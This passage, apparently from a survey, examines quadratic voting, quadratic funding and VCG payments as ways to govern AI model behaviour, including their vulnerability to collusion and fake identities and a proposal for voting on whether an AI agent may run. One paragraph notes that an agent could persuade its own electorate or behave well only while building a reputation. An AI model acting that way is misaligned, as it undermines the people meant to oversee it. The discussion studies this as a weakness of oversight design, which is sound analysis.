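A rising price gives people a reason to split purchases with others. Ten votes cost one person $100, but two people can buy five each for a total of $50. A group that acts together also wants more votes, because each member takes the others' gains into account. Weyl calculates that, for the same total stake, a group of M people buys M times as many votes as its members would buy separately.

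In the three-department example with p = 0.1, departments 2 and 3 buy 2.5 and 1.5 votes on their own. If they pool their interests, each buys 4 votes, as if it had the whole $80 at stake, for a total of 8. If department 1 had $100 at stake, it would buy only 5 votes and lose, and the firm would get the worse outcome.

Weyl uses California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage to estimate how large a conspiracy would have to be in an electorate of that size. If a few people have very large stakes and nobody suspects a conspiracy, three to seven people might be enough. The number rises to nearly 100 if members can secretly break the agreement when it suits them, and to about 1,000 if other voters expect a conspiracy and buy more votes in response. These figures are rough approximations and don't apply to small groups.

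Giving voters equal credits doesn't prevent collusion. Suppose one voter cares only about caution and another only about brevity. Acting alone, each casts 10 votes on their own question. If they agree to split their credits equally between the two questions, each question gets 7.1 votes from each voter, or 14.1 in total. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) derives the same √2 gain for two voters who each want money for a different project.

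Opponents can trade as well. If one voter casts 5 votes for caution and another casts 3 against, they can agree to cast 2 and 0 instead. The net result is the same, and they save 21 and 9 credits, respectively, to use elsewhere. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a group can make such a trade without any member losing whenever its members vote on both sides of a question. The researchers expect similar opportunities in almost any real election.

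Whether such trades are an abuse is debatable. A participant in *quadratic voting and collusion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compares them to the open alliance between the Teamsters union and the American civil rights movement. People who trade votes also learn what matters to others. But anyone outside the alliance loses influence, and the trades favor the well connected, who may not have the most at stake.

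Selling votes for cash is a more serious problem, because it lets wealth buy influence again. The same discussion quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, warning that if people can sell their votes, the system collapses into one dollar, one vote. His remedy is a ballot so private that voters can't prove how they voted. This secrecy also makes vote swaps hard to enforce, since neither side can check that the other kept the bargain. But it would be difficult to keep votes secret among a few hospitals, which could often work out one another's votes from the totals.

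Economists disagree about whether collusion is worse under quadratic voting than under ordinary voting. *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* argues that under quadratic prices a block's advantage keeps growing with its size, because a larger block wants to buy more votes. According to a later note on the post, however, blocks also gain from internal vote trading under ordinary voting, and that gain grows with size too. One reader replies that ordinary voting is like pricing votes with an infinitely high exponent, which gives people the strongest reason to obtain votes from others.

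### Posing as several people

A person who divides a fixed budget equally among n identities gets √n times as many votes. With 100 credits, they can cast 10 votes under one identity, or 20 under four identities with 25 credits each. If each new identity comes with its own 100 credits, they can cast 40 votes under four. Four identities would also quadruple a person's votes in an ordinary election, but governments have long experience of checking who is on the electoral roll.

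On a blockchain, anyone can open as many accounts, or wallets, as they like. Bennett and colleagues asked whether fees for opening wallets and casting votes could stop people from splitting their tokens across wallets. Suppose votes equal the square root of a wallet's balance and each wallet costs one token in fees. A person with 10,000 tokens in a single wallet gets about 100 votes. If they open 5,000 wallets instead, they pay 5,000 tokens in fees and have one token left for each wallet, which gives them 5,000 votes. With twice as many tokens, they could get twice as many votes.

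Bennett and colleagues prove that under any rule that bases votes only on wallet balances, an attacker who splits tokens across wallets can gain votes at least in proportion to their money, so long as some balance earns a vote and the cost per wallet is fixed. Higher wallet fees lower the number of votes per token but don't restore the square root. Honest voters who keep their tokens in one wallet are worse off relative to the attacker than if every token counted as one vote. A fee that rose with each extra wallet could help, but the system would have to know which wallets belonged to the same person.

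Hospitals could easily check one another's identities, but they would have to decide what counts as one party. A chain of four hospitals would get 400 credits if each hospital counts as a party, but 100 if the whole chain counts as one. Two independent hospitals that merged could lose half their credits. Anonymous users of a public assistant may resent identity checks.

### Quadratic funding

Quadratic voting needs a list of questions. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* extends the idea to cases where anyone may propose a project and people contribute money to the ones they value. A project receives

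(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual contributions. If one person gives $4, the project gets $4. If four people give $1 each, it gets $16, and a sponsor or the taxpayer supplies the other $12.

The subsidy corrects for free-riding. With ordinary donations, people stop giving when another dollar for the project is worth less than a dollar to them, even if it is worth much more to everyone together. With the subsidy, if four people each give $1, an extra dollar from one of them brings the project about $4. Each person therefore keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth 25 cents to them. At that point it is worth $1 to the four together, so funding should stop there.

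The argument assumes quasi-linear utility, verified identities, a fair distribution of wealth and enough outside money to pay the subsidy. Without identity checks, one person could give $1 under each of four names and collect the same $12. Verified people can also gain by funding each other's projects. If two project owners each put $100 into their own project, each project gets $100. If each owner instead splits the $100 evenly between the two projects, each project gets $200. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) calls this reciprocal backing and shows that the incentive to do it shrinks when the sponsor has too little money to pay the full subsidy.

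*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) points out that the number of votes a set of voice credits produces is the square root of the funding that the same amounts would produce under the funding formula, so changes to the voting rule can be carried over to the funding formula, and vice versa.

### Resourced Authority

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) applies the funding formula to AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Its mechanism determines whether an agent may run and how much computing it may use, but doesn't set the agent's values.

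In each period, verified people contribute a special governance currency either to let the agent run or to stop it. The mechanism applies the quadratic formula to each side's contributions separately to produce two scores. The agent may start if the supporting score reaches a minimum and exceeds the opposing score by a set margin. An agent already running needs a smaller margin to continue. The difference between the scores determines the agent's computing budget, up to a safety limit that no amount of support can raise. The proposal would enforce the budget with a signed licence that the computer chip checks. If the agent doesn't get permission, contributors get their currency back, with a bonus for having committed early.

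In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 units each and one objector gives 36. The supporters score (5 × 2)² = 100 and the objector scores 6² = 36, so the agent may run if the margins are met. Under a simple sum, the objector would have stopped it by 36 to 20.

The result depends heavily on identity checks. If the objector poses as four people giving 9 units each, the opposing score becomes (4 × 3)² = 144, and the agent stops. Three identities giving 12 units each would also stop it, with a score of 108. Chandra and colleagues assume that an outside system guarantees one identity per person. Even with perfect checks, an objector who could transfer currency might hand 9 units to each of three friends to give in opposition, and get the same 144.

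The formula can also favour the larger group even when the smaller one would be harmed more than the larger one would benefit. In quadratic voting, people with larger stakes choose to spend disproportionately more, and the square root cancels this out. Chandra and colleagues instead assume that people are willing to contribute up to the full value of their stake, but still take the square root. If the objector's 36 units measure real harm and the supporters' 20 units measure real benefit, the agent runs even though it does more harm than good. To reduce this problem, the mechanism requires the agent's operator to post a bond, which goes to objectors if an independent review finds that the agent harmed them.

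The paper describes the mechanism as a good fit for agents with a definable community, such as one that allocates a city's resources or runs a shared laboratory, and a poor fit for general-purpose chatbots, partly because their users don't form a bounded community. It leaves open what to do about an agent that influences its own electorate. A capable agent could persuade people to support it, or behave well only while it is building a reputation, and identity checks don't help when the supporters are real people.

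Chandra and colleagues give each person an endowment of governance currency but don't specify how it is issued. If people buy it with money, wealth still affects the result. A rich objector who gave 121 units would outscore the five supporters without using any false names. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their formula only partially corrects for wealth, but they also describe wealth as "filtered out".

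If everyone receives the same amount for free, wealth matters much less, but so does the size of a person's stake. Suppose each of the six people gets 4 units that are useless outside the current decision. Everyone then contributes all 4, and the scores are 100 for the larger group and 4 for the objector. The larger group wins every time, because the objector can no longer show that the agent would do them serious harm.

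If people could save units from one period to the next, the currency would resemble storable votes, and the objector could save units for the decisions that mattered most. The paper's main theorem would then need a new proof. It subtracts each contribution from the value of the outcome, which treats the currency as money and assumes, as VCG does, that a unit of it is worth a unit of well-being to everyone.

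## The moral case for and against buying influence

Under one person, one vote, everybody has the same say, however rich they are and however much they care. VCG payments, quadratic prices and voice credits all give up that equality to take account of people's stakes. Most of the moral debate about this concerns political elections. The most direct proposal there is a vote market, in which citizens could legally buy and sell votes.

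### Strong preferences and free exchange

One argument for payment concerns minorities who care strongly about a decision. A good decision takes into account how much it matters to each person, but equal votes record only which side each person is on. Having people pay for influence reveals how much they care, so it should produce better decisions.

Posner and Weyl imagine a town deciding whether to build a park. The park is worth $100 each to 10,000 people, and 11,000 others would each pay $2 to avoid it. The majority votes it down, and the town misses out on a net gain of $978,000. Taking turns in the majority doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every project gives two groups $100 each and costs a third group $300. If the groups take turns bearing the loss, majority rule approves every project, and after three projects each group is $100 poorer.

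Supermajority rules and judicial review also protect minorities, but Posner and Weyl argue that they give minorities either too little power or enough to cause gridlock. Attempts to measure how strongly voters feel date back at least to ancient Sparta, where judges shut in a nearby house decided votes by how loudly the assembly shouted.

The park example shows that strength of preference matters, but not that money is the right way to measure it. If a dollar were worth a hundred times as much to the opponents as to the supporters, the park would do more harm than good. Equal votes also reflect strength of preference to some extent, because people who hardly care often don't vote.

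The philosopher Christopher Freiman made a broader case for vote markets in 2014. *Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth* (Archer, Engelen and Ivanković, 2017) describes and criticises it. Freiman argues that people trade only when each side expects to gain. If one citizen would rather have $50 than a vote, and another would rather have the vote than $50, a ban on the sale leaves both worse off.

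One objection to buying influence is that everyone else has to live with the result. Freiman replies that this is equally true when one citizen persuades another to vote differently, and nobody wants to ban persuasion. But persuasion, unlike a payment, gives the listener a reason to think one outcome is better. A VCG payment charges each party for the loss it causes, but the losers don't receive the money, so they don't gain from the exchange. The argument from mutual benefit fits the earlier trade between the legal and sales departments better, because both departments gained.

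Freiman also argues that since citizens are already free to vote selfishly, foolishly or not at all, they should be free to sell their votes too. *Impartiality and democracy* (Jeffers, 2022) describes a reply from the philosopher James Stacey Taylor. He argues that a vote market can't exist unless institutions support it, so its advocates are asking for more than to be left alone and have to justify the request.

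### When wealth becomes power

The most common objection to vote markets is that the rich would buy influence and the poor would sell it. In 2017 work on quadratic voting that Jeffers quotes, the philosopher Ben Laurence and the economist Itai Sher distinguish the complaint that selling votes may lead to worse decisions from the complaint that it may be unfair even when the decisions are good.

Whether the decisions are worse depends on whether rich and poor want different things. Suppose a change to an assistant would cost each of 10 rich users 9 units of well-being and benefit each of 90 poorer users. A dollar is worth 20 times as much to a poorer user as to a rich one. The results depend on how much each poorer user gains:

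| Gain to each poorer user | Better outcome | Majority vote | Votes sold at quadratic prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 unit | No change | Change | No change |
| Between 1 and 20 units | Change | Change | No change |
| More than 20 units | Change | Change | Change |

Majority voting fails in the top row, where many people with little at stake outvote a few with a lot. Selling votes fails in the middle row, where people with more money outbid people with greater need.

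If rich and poor users have the same mix of preferences, the middle row no longer applies. Wealth then multiplies the votes on both sides equally, and quadratic voting picks the better outcome as long as everyone has the same odds of affecting the result. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, might therefore sell votes on some questions but not others. For example, rich and poor users may have similar views on how chatty an assistant should be, but they are less likely to agree on how much it should help tenants challenge a landlord.

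The losers can't rely on a later vote to compensate them. Suppose the next vote is on whether to move $1,000 from the winners to the losers. The losers would pay up to $1,000 for the transfer, and the winners would pay up to $1,000 to prevent it. Quadratic voting would end in a tie, even if the losers are much poorer.

The fairness complaint is about procedure. People disagree about what is just and about what will make them better off, so they need a way of deciding that the losing side can accept. For major public decisions, this means consulting citizens and giving them an equal opportunity to influence the result. If two countries go to war for equally good reasons but only one let its citizens decide, the other country's citizens have a complaint whether or not the war was wise.

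Selling votes violates this requirement when wealth is unequal. At the extreme, poor citizens can't afford any votes, which is much the same as having no right to vote. If everyone were equally rich, the requirement would allow some people to buy more votes than others, because everyone would have the same chance to buy them.

Defenders of payment reply that money already buys influence through lobbying and campaign donations. Posner and Weyl expect quadratic voting to produce fairer results than the present system, and they argue that the taboo against buying votes reflects the harm money does under ordinary majority rule. Even if they are right, an advantage for the rich written into the voting rules is an official statement that poorer citizens' say matters less, and a clearer one than informal influence.

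Another reply is that equal votes don't guarantee equal influence, since a permanent minority can lose every time. This is a real weakness of majority rule, but it doesn't fix in advance which group will lose, whereas selling votes always favours the rich, who already have other kinds of power.

A defender can also ask why votes should be equal when most people accept unequal houses and cars. An equal say over the rules helps to justify those other inequalities, because people at the bottom can more reasonably accept an economic system if they have a fair chance to change it. But equal influence is not an absolute requirement, and a large enough gain in well-being might outweigh it.

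### Can regulation keep the rich from dominating?

Taylor has tried to design a vote market that the rich can't dominate. He doesn't advocate such markets and rejects many of the arguments for them, but he thinks regulation can answer the objection about wealth.

His example is a society of 30 poor people with $10,000 each, 60 middle-class people with $500,000 each and 10 rich people with $100 million each. He sets the price of a vote in proportion to the seller's wealth, at $1, $50 and $10,000. Buyers must take votes in packages that match the population, with three from poor people, six from middle-class people and one from a rich person. He also requires at least two competing buyers with equal budgets, so that sellers choose between them for reasons other than price.

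Archer and colleagues show that this achieves little. A package costs $10,303, more than a poor person owns, while a single rich person could buy every vote in the society for $103,030, about 0.1% of their wealth. Requiring equal budgets helps less than it seems to. If the other 90 citizens each contributed half of their wealth, they would raise $15.15 million, which one rich person could match with about 15% of their own. The pricing rule also pays a rich seller 10,000 times as much as a poor one for an equal vote.

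The state could close these gaps by allowing only political parties to buy votes and by capping donations and budgets. But the market would then lose most of its appeal. Fixed prices are a poor measure of how strongly a seller feels, and individuals could no longer buy votes to express a strong preference. Parties would also spend money on votes they would have won anyway. Archer and colleagues conclude that a vote market either lets the rich dominate or is too restricted to deliver its benefits.

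They present this as generally true but test it on only one proposal. Weighted VCG, which corrects each party's report for its wealth, might avoid the dilemma in a small group such as the hospitals, though probably not in a national election.

### Buying votes among people who are equally rich

Lippert-Rasmussen (2022), in *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism*, argues that buying votes is wrong even when wealth plays no part. In his example, three campers stuck in the wilderness must choose between making fishing rods and making bows and arrows, and someone on the winning side will enforce the choice with a gun. Two prefer fishing. The third pays one of them a small sum to vote for hunting, and hunting wins. Lippert-Rasmussen's intuition is that the unpaid camper who wanted to fish has no obligation to accept the result.

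He argues that people who decide something together should treat one another as equals, meaning that each person's view of what the group should do counts the same. The seller still thinks fishing is better and votes for hunting only because of a private payment, so the vote doesn't resolve the disagreement. The deal also prevents the remaining camper's view from counting equally. All this would be true even if the seller were the richest of the three, or if everyone had the same chance to buy votes.

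The argument relies heavily on the reader's reaction to the example, and Lippert-Rasmussen admits that he has little to say to someone who sees nothing wrong with the deal. Critics also ask what would be wrong if all three had agreed beforehand to allow such payments. He finds this challenge powerful, but answers that the agreement would have authority only if the group had made it without anyone buying votes.

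Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't object to every kind of trade. He thinks a camper who cares about dinner may swap votes with one who hates collecting firewood, because each still votes for what they think the group should do. This answers another of Freiman's arguments, that selling votes is no different from legislators trading support for one another's bills. He also accepts a scheme in which the campers have equal sums of money that they can spend only on group decisions, and the option that attracts the most money wins.

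VCG payments resemble this scheme more than they resemble the deal between the campers. In a truthful mechanism, nobody has a reason to report a preference they don't have. The camper who wants to hunt would pay to have the strength of that wish counted, and the other two would still report that they prefer fishing. Lippert-Rasmussen's objection applies more clearly to the conspiracy in which department 1 reports that it wants a frank assistant in return for a share of the $40 saved. If some parties have more money than others, the objection about wealth still applies to VCG payments.

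### Impartial judgement

Courts exclude jurors with ties to either side, and judges step aside when they have a conflict of interest. Jeffers argues that voters without a personal stake are valuable for similar reasons. They take a wider range of considerations into account than people with a strong interest do, so a system that gives more weight to strong interests loses some of the impartial voters' judgement.

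His example is a state that votes on ten proposals, one of them a tax on electronic cigarettes. Under one person, one vote, a citizen with no stake in the tax loses nothing by voting on it. If citizens instead have ten credits each to divide among the proposals, they will save their credits for the proposals that affect them most. Smokers, sellers, health groups and parents of teenagers will then have more influence over the tax, and everyone else will have less.

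Jeffers expects several bad effects. Harms that are large in total but small for each person, such as the nuisance of second-hand vapour, will get less attention. People who can't vote, including children, foreigners and future generations, will have fewer impartial voters to appeal to. Those who draft proposals will have less reason to moderate them, because they can win by motivating their own supporters.

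Advocates of credits reply that people with a strong interest in a question know more about it and have more reason to get it right. Jeffers answers that people can also have a strong interest in an outcome that harms others. Interested people may also look only for information that supports their side. But he acknowledges that impartial voters may be badly informed, and he has no measurements of how much their votes improve decisions. He thinks credits probably work better than equal votes when everyone affected can vote, the opposing sides are about equally strong, and outsiders suffer little harm.

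His example also uses a flat price per vote, and a quadratic price weakens the effect. Suppose a voter has 100 credits and cares nine times as much about one proposal as about each of the nine others. At a flat price, the voter does best to spend all 100 credits on the favourite, but at a quadratic price, the best ballot has about 9.5 votes on the favourite and about 1.05 on each of the others. People with little at stake in a proposal therefore keep some say, but it takes nine of them to match one person for whom it is the most important on the ballot.

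Payments in money do more damage to impartial judgement. Someone may have a well-considered view about what an assistant should tell teenagers about smoking but be unwilling to pay anything to promote it. A VCG rule would value that view at zero. Other people would pay to promote a moral conviction, but then their wealth would affect how much the conviction counted.

### A case for some inequality

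In *Political Quality*, Estlund also cares about the quality of decisions, but he is more favourable to money. He argues that decisions improve with more discussion as well as with more equal discussion. A debate in which one side speaks for 60 minutes and the other for 50 is probably more informative than one in which each speaks for two. Some inequality may be better if the only way to make everyone equal is to cut most of the discussion.

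He illustrates this with a city of 200,000 voters who each contribute $5 to political campaigns, for a total of $1 million. The city then sells vouchers that are each worth $50 to a campaign, but the price rises with each one a voter buys. The first costs $50, the second $87.50 and the fifth $468.95. If 5% of voters buy between one and five vouchers, the surcharges pay for a free voucher worth about $14 for everyone else. The smallest contribution rises from $5 to about $19, the largest is $255, and the total reaches $5.1 million.

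Estlund rules out any justification that assumes the rich are wiser, because reasonable people could reject it. He also argues that unequal influence expresses disrespect only when disrespect is the reason for it, and that a rule meant to give everyone more input has a different reason. This challenges the idea that a formal advantage for wealth is always insulting.

But he assumes, rather than argues, that more input improves decisions. He can't say whether the gain in his example outweighs the harm from inequality. He also keeps votes equal, so he defends paying for a larger part in the discussion but not in the decision. For a shared model, his argument would support letting a rich hospital pay for extra safety tests that all the hospitals can examine, plus a surcharge to fund tests that poorer hospitals choose. It gives much less support to a VCG payment that the provider keeps.

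### Which objections voice credits answer

Replacing dollars with equal credits answers the objection about wealth, provided that people can't sell their credits or votes. Jeffers adds that it also answers the objection that a vote, like a juror's verdict, should not be for sale. People can use credits to shift their influence from one question to another, but they can't turn it into money. For the same reason, Lippert-Rasmussen's objection doesn't apply to credits, which work much like the campers' equal sums reserved for group decisions.

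Joint ownership illustrates the difference. If two people own a boat together, one can't claim control of it just by caring about it more. But if they own a boat, a cabin and a car, they can agree that each will have more say over what matters most to them. Laurence and Sher use a similar analogy and consider credits promising for that reason.

Jeffers objects that replacing dollars with credits removes the money but still treats voting as a form of exchange. Credits still encourage people to give up influence where they are impartial and concentrate it where they have something to gain. They also leave out anyone who has no credits.

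The change also weakens the original argument for quadratic voting. Since credits can't show that one person has more at stake than another, the park's supporters could no longer count on winning. Defenders of credits therefore can't just reuse the argument for selling votes, and have to argue that equal budgets are fair in themselves, even when some people have much more at stake than others.

### Is a model's behaviour a political decision?

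These arguments concern decisions that bind people who disagree. Choices about a model often involve contested values, such as whether it should mention faith to someone in mourning. But a provider can't physically force anyone to comply, whereas the campers in Lippert-Rasmussen's example had to obey someone with a gun. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that a company's shareholders may buy one another's votes. Shareholders can already get more say by buying more shares, they invest to make money, and nobody expects them to have an equal voice.

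A firm's internal assistant is closest to this case. The owner may use payments to find out what the departments need, just as it may use budgets or meetings, and no department has a right to an equal say. Employees may still object to how the assistant treats them, but those complaints are about working conditions and would arise however the firm set its behaviour.

Some behaviour looks like an ordinary product feature, such as a car's speed, and few people think it unjust that customers pay more for a faster car. The comparison holds if a customer pays for a blunter assistant and only that customer's copy changes. With a shared model, the payment also changes what other customers get, as if one diner had paid a restaurant to change everybody's meal.

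A group of hospitals is more like a club. The hospitals know one another, can write their own rules, and can decline to join if they dislike the terms. They could all agree, before any payments, to let a weighted VCG rule settle later disputes, which would satisfy Lippert-Rasmussen's condition for consent. Patients wouldn't be party to that agreement, though, so the hospitals would need some other way to represent them.

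A public assistant is harder to classify, and much depends on whether users can leave. Selling influence over one model would matter little if users who disliked it could choose from many providers offering different models. But the 21 models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested clustered around similar values despite coming from different developers, so a user who wanted something else would have gained little by switching. Switching is also expensive for a business that has built its work around one model.

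The case for treating a model's behaviour as political grows stronger as one provider or several similar ones come to serve most of the public. A small provider that sells influence affects its own customers, but a dominant one could change what a large part of a country reads about vaccines or elections, even though nobody forces people to use it. If a government uses a model to decide who receives benefits, the state can also enforce the decision, so selling influence over the model would be very close to selling influence over the law.

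### People who never pay and can't be counted

Even if users can leave, that doesn't settle whether buying influence is fair to the other people a model affects. A patient may depend on a doctor's AI assistant without choosing it, and a job applicant may never learn that an employer used one. Like the non-voters Jeffers worries about, these people can't take part in an exchange without something to spend.

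A VCG payment covers only the harm to people who take part in the mechanism. It leaves out everyone else unless someone reports on their behalf. In the three-department example, the frank style wins by $80 to $60. Suppose the firm's customers would lose $40 from a frank assistant but have no part in the mechanism. If the firm counted them, the cautious style would win by $100 to $80. The firm therefore makes the wrong choice even if every department reports honestly and pays exactly what it owes.

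Equal votes have the same gap, since they count only the people on the electoral roll. Unlike a state with its list of citizens, a provider has no list of everyone a widely used model affects. It could give each account one vote, but that would leave out people who never use the assistant and give extra votes to anyone with several accounts. It would also give the same weight to someone who opened the assistant once and someone who relies on it for medical advice.

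One person, one vote therefore isn't an obvious default for a public assistant, but this does little to justify selling influence. The difficulty is working out whom to include, and charging for influence would include only those who can pay. Unless the provider sets up some other procedure, it decides alone, which fails the test of consulting the people affected. A provider that sold influence would consult some of them, but it could leave the rest worse off if it had previously protected their interests and now had a reason to favour paying customers.

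Jeffers suggests a method for referendums that suits this problem better. The state would choose citizens at random, have both sides present their case, and let the group decide as a jury does. A provider could draw such a panel from the general population, including people who don't use its model, without listing everyone affected. Each person would be equally likely to be chosen, and most members would have no large personal stake. The provider would still have to decide how many places each country gets and who should speak for children.

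Elected legislatures could also protect people who don't pay, by limiting what a model may do to outsiders. The provider could still sell influence over matters within those limits, such as tone or length. Citizens would then have an equal vote on how far the market extends. But a legislature represents only its own citizens, so people in countries with weak regulation would depend on rules made elsewhere.

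## Payment rules and auctions tested on language models

Economists designed the VCG payment for decisions such as whether to build a park, where someone can list the options and pick the best one. A language model has too many possible versions to list, and a provider can look for a good one only by training. The parties also can't state a dollar value for every text a model might write. Researchers handle these two problems differently depending on whether the parties pay during training or when the model writes a reply.

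### Charging groups for their effect on training

In Sun and colleagues' scheme, each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider trains the shared model to maximise

(w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + … + wₙ × vₙ) − D

where wᵢ is the size of group i, vᵢ is the average score that its reward model gives the trained model's answers, and D is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ordinary VCG payment makes no allowance for D, which isn't a loss to any of the groups. Sun and colleagues therefore subtract it from the others' total value before they compare that total with and without group i.

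Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often. Group 1 has two members, who each value A at 1 and B at 0. Group 2 has one member, who values B at 1 and A at 0. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty at a weight of 1, training has these results:

| Groups taking part | Chance of answer A | Group 1's value | Group 2's value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 73% | 1.46 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
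| Only group 1 | 88% | 1.76 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Only group 2 | 27% | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

Group 1 reduces group 2's value from 0.73 to 0.27 and leaves the penalty unchanged, so it pays 0.46. Group 2 reduces group 1's value by 0.30, but it also keeps the model closer to its starting point, which lowers the penalty by 0.22, so it pays only 0.08. If group 1 claimed to have four members, A would appear 95% of the time and group 1's value would rise to 1.91. But its payment would also rise, to 1.07, leaving it with 0.83 instead of 1.00.

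A group that had the model to itself would still pay for the drift (0.33 for group 1). The provider collects that money even if the drift harms nobody.

Without payments, as an earlier section described, a group that sees some value in every answer gains by understating its value for the one it likes least. A group that already values its least favourite answer at zero can't do this. For a broad class of penalties, Sun and colleagues derive a formula for how a small change in each reported score would affect this second kind of group. They argue that these effects are unlikely to all be zero, as they would have to be for honesty to be the group's best strategy.

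The provider has little freedom to choose a different payment rule. Sun and colleagues prove that, under the Kullback–Leibler penalty and some others, any two payment rules that make honesty optimal differ only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect. Holmström's similar result doesn't apply here because it requires reports that can change gradually, and a group can't grow gradually from two members to three. Sun and colleagues get around this by considering a group that likes all answers equally. The size of such a group doesn't affect the training, so they can use this case to link reports of two members to reports of three.

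### When training is noisy or too expensive

A provider has to estimate how well a model's answers suit each group, and the estimates contain errors. Sun and colleagues prove that if no estimate is off by more than ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model. With errors of at most 0.01, a group of 300 members can gain at most 6, compared with a maximum possible value of 300, so it might not bother to look for a profitable lie.

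The bound offers limited reassurance because ε is the largest error on any possible text. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and badly wrong on strange ones, and training tends to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. The bound also doesn't cover lies about a group's size.

It also assumes that the provider finds the best model for the scores it has. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, reject VCG for this reason. They argue that finding the exact optimum is intractable, and that VCG no longer guarantees honesty when the provider uses a worse model. A group could then profit from a false report that happened to steer the training towards a better model. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives some reason to take this seriously, since reinforcement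 learning can settle on a poor solution without warning. But exploiting the flaw deliberately would be difficult, because a group would have to predict how the training would go wrong.

Computing cost is a more immediate obstacle. To calculate a group's charge, the provider must know what model it would have trained without that group, so n groups require n extra training runs. If a run costs $50,000, four hospitals would spend $200,000 just to work out what each owes. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts.

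One option is to use the intermediate copies that developers usually save during the main run. The provider finds the copy that would have suited the other groups best, which takes no extra training and never produces a negative charge. But a group's report influences the copies, so the group might be able to lower its charge by lying. The charges can also be too low. In the two-group example, every copy lies between the even split and the final 73% for A, so none favours group 2. The best copy for group 2 is the starting model, so group 1 would pay 0.34 instead of 0.46.

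The other shortcut is to train without the group but stop early. The group has no influence over that run, so it can't reduce its charge by lying. But the half-trained model may suit the other groups less well than the final model, and then the provider owes the group money. If the run without group 2 stopped when A had reached 60%, the provider would have to pay group 2 about 0.17.

Both shortcuts make only the charges cheaper to calculate. Honesty is still guaranteed only if the main run finds the best model.

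### The tests on Llama-2 7B

Sun and colleagues tested their scheme on two tasks. In one, the model was an assistant for the harmlessness and humour groups described earlier. In the other, it summarised Reddit posts for a group that cared about faithfulness and a group that cared about general summary quality. The groups' sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

The researchers trained one model on each reward model, blended the results in various proportions, and had the provider choose the best model from this list rather than retrain for every possible report. When reports were free, a group benefited from overstating its size or its differences from the other group. Once it had to pay, it did best by reporting honestly in every case.

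They also simulated three groups, using scores published in another study. The groups had 4, 5 and 3 members and valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. The results for the helpfulness group were as follows:

| Size claimed, relative to the truth | Value to the group | Payment | What the group keeps | Total value to all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
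| Honest | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 1.5 times | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| Double | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| Triple | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

The table shows how much a group can gain by misreporting when reports are free. The helpfulness group would more than triple its own value by doubling its claimed size, and would lower the other two groups' combined value by 4.75. The finding that honesty does best under the payments is less informative, because the theorem guarantees it whenever the provider can find the best model, which is always possible on a finite list.

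The list of models also stayed the same whatever the groups reported. A provider would have to build the list from the reward models that the groups submit, so a false report could change which models are on it. The guarantee doesn't cover false reports that change the list.

A group that lies slightly about its preferences loses very little. Sun and colleagues simulated 100,000 random games with five groups and ten possible outcomes. When one group added 0.01 to its score for its favourite outcome and took 0.01 off its least favourite, it gained an average of 0.0087 in value before payments but ended up 0.0008 worse off after them. When the lie was a tenth as large, the loss was less than a seventieth as large. Noise in a real training run could easily hide losses this small, so the payments deter large exaggerations better than slight ones.

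### Charging individual annotators

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply the same kind of charge to annotators in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Each annotator divides 100% among the candidate answers to show how strongly they favour each one. The developer pools these opinions and trains the model on the result.

One of their pooling rules takes the lowest percentage that anyone gives each answer and scales the results up so they total 100%. Suppose one annotator favours the first of two answers by 60 to 40, and all the others favour the second by 80 to 20. The lowest figures are 20% and 40%, so the pooled opinion is 33 to 67. If the first annotator instead reports about 87 to 13, the pooled opinion becomes 60 to 40, which is what that annotator wanted.

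Park and colleagues assume that annotators want the pooled opinion to be as close as possible to their own. Each annotator's charge is the amount by which their participation increases the distance between the pooled opinion and everyone else's. One version of the rule uses geometric averages and measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In an example with one annotator at 60 to 40 and two at 20 to 80, honest reports give a pooled opinion of 31 to 69. This is 0.17 away from the first annotator's view, and that annotator pays 0.07. To move the pooled opinion to 60 to 40, they would have to claim 98 to 2, which would reduce their distance to zero but raise their charge to 0.76.

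This takes much less computation than Sun and colleagues' charge, because the developer works it out from the labels before any training starts. To leave out an annotator, the developer recalculates an average instead of training another model. But annotators with a stake in the outcome care about how the trained model behaves, and the pooled opinion on one question is only a rough guide to that behavior.

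The charge is also highest for people with unusual views. In the example, the two annotators who agree pay 0.02 each, less than a third of what the dissenter pays, though the dissenter is equally honest. If a company deducted the charges from wages, dissenters would earn less for the same work, and some might quit. The remaining annotators would then be less diverse, although the scheme is meant to handle diverse preferences.

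Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could impose the charges as a tax, or that a large AI company could adjust what it pays each annotator. They haven't tested either idea. Their experiments use summaries of Reddit posts to compare ways of learning and combining different people's preferences, and nobody in them pays anything. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* avoids payments partly because settling up with mobile users after every query would be expensive.

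### An auction for every word

Dütting and colleagues designed an auction that sells influence over each token (a word or piece of a word) without changing the trained models. At each step, the auction gives the text so far to every advertiser's model, and each model returns its probabilities for the next token. The auction averages these probabilities, weighted by the advertisers' bids, then draws the next token at random from the result and adds it to the text.

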